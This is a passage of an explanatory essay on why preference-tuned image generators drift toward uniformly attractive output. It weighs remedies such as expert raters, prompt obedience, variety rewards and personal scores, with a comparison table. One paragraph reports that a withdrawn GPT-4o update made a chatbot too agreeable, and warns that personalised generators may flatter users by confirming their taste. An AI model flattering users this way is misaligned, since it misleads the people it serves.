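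Experts could also make a generator narrower, because they agree with each other. If raters prefer one of two equally common outputs 75% of the time, tuning with β at 0.1 would make the generator produce that one in more than 99.99% of the cases where it produces either. HPSv3 is a reason for concern, because its raters were chosen for agreeing with professional artists and it is the scorer most biased against unattractive pictures.

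Krea's in-house annotators know the model well enough to notice its bad habits, but this doesn't make them good judges of art.

### Doing what the user asked

Guo and colleagues would let general taste set the default but give explicit requests priority over it. They recommend reward models that value unconventional styles, a control for turning aesthetic tuning down or off, more varied data and annotators, and openness about what developers reward.

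Ordinary training in following instructions may not be enough to avoid the narrowing. Guo and colleagues tested PrefFlux, a version of Flux Dev tuned to follow complex prompts. Asking for an unattractive picture lowered its attractiveness score by 2.8 points, slightly less than the 3.2-point drop for Flux Dev. Developers probably have to include requests for bleak or ugly pictures in the training.

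Developers also have to decide how to combine the scores for following the prompt and for attractiveness. Krea 2's training breaks each prompt into requirements, which could include bleakness, and checks the picture against them. Suppose a golden harbour scores 0.9 for attractiveness but only 0.5 for the prompt because it meets half the requirements, while a bleak harbour scores 0.3 for attractiveness and 1 for meeting them all. If the developers add the two scores, the golden harbour wins by 1.4 to 1.3. If they count attractiveness only when a picture meets every requirement, the bleak harbour wins by 1.3 to 0.5.

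This would answer Kundera's charge that kitsch excludes whatever people find unacceptable, because users could ask for it. But everyone who types only "a harbour" would still get the golden one, and someone who has seen few other harbours may not think to ask for anything else.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Too alike? | Ignores requests? | Poor work? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen taste | Helps only if people can choose between generators | May help | Depends on the team's taste | Users with other tastes lose out |
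| Reward for variety | Helps | No direct help | No direct help | Developers must balance it against quality |
| Resemblance to human work | Helps | No direct help | Helps if the examples are good | Unstable training |
| Personal scores | Helps between users | Helps with unstated wishes | No direct help | Data from every user, and a risk of flattery |
| Expert raters | May make it worse | No direct help | May help | Expert time, and another group's taste |
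| Obedience | Leaves the default alone | Helps | Helps users who know what to ask for | Users must do the work |

Several of these methods are unstable. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, adding a variety reward to the quality reward had little effect at a weight of 1, while weights of 10 and 100 increased variety but reduced accuracy. This is why MoDA and DivLM reward variety only in answers that are already good enough. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator whole stories, it relied mainly on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. They had to give the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

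Some methods require extra computation after training. A MoDA user who wants six varied answers has to generate all six. Bai and colleagues' method avoids training a generator for each user but has to optimise the noise for every picture.

Personal scores carry the greatest risk of flattery, because they are trained on what a user already likes. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o showed how rewarding users' approval can make a chatbot too agreeable. A picture generator can flatter its user by repeatedly confirming their taste. K2 Studio, for example, has a "More" button that uses a picture the user likes as the starting point for the next ones. Each person's pictures might then become more alike even as different people's pictures diverge. In the golden harbours example, the group would still benefit, since everyone would see more variety in other people's pictures.

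Making output more varied or better suited to each user does little to answer Kulka's complaint. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer by treating variety as only one part of creativity, which also requires novelty and surprise, and by training models on several of these qualities directly. But surprise is easier to produce than a new thought about the subject. The jar of laughter that shattered on the floorboards was also surprising, at least the first time, and rewarding surprise could lead models to produce more images like it.
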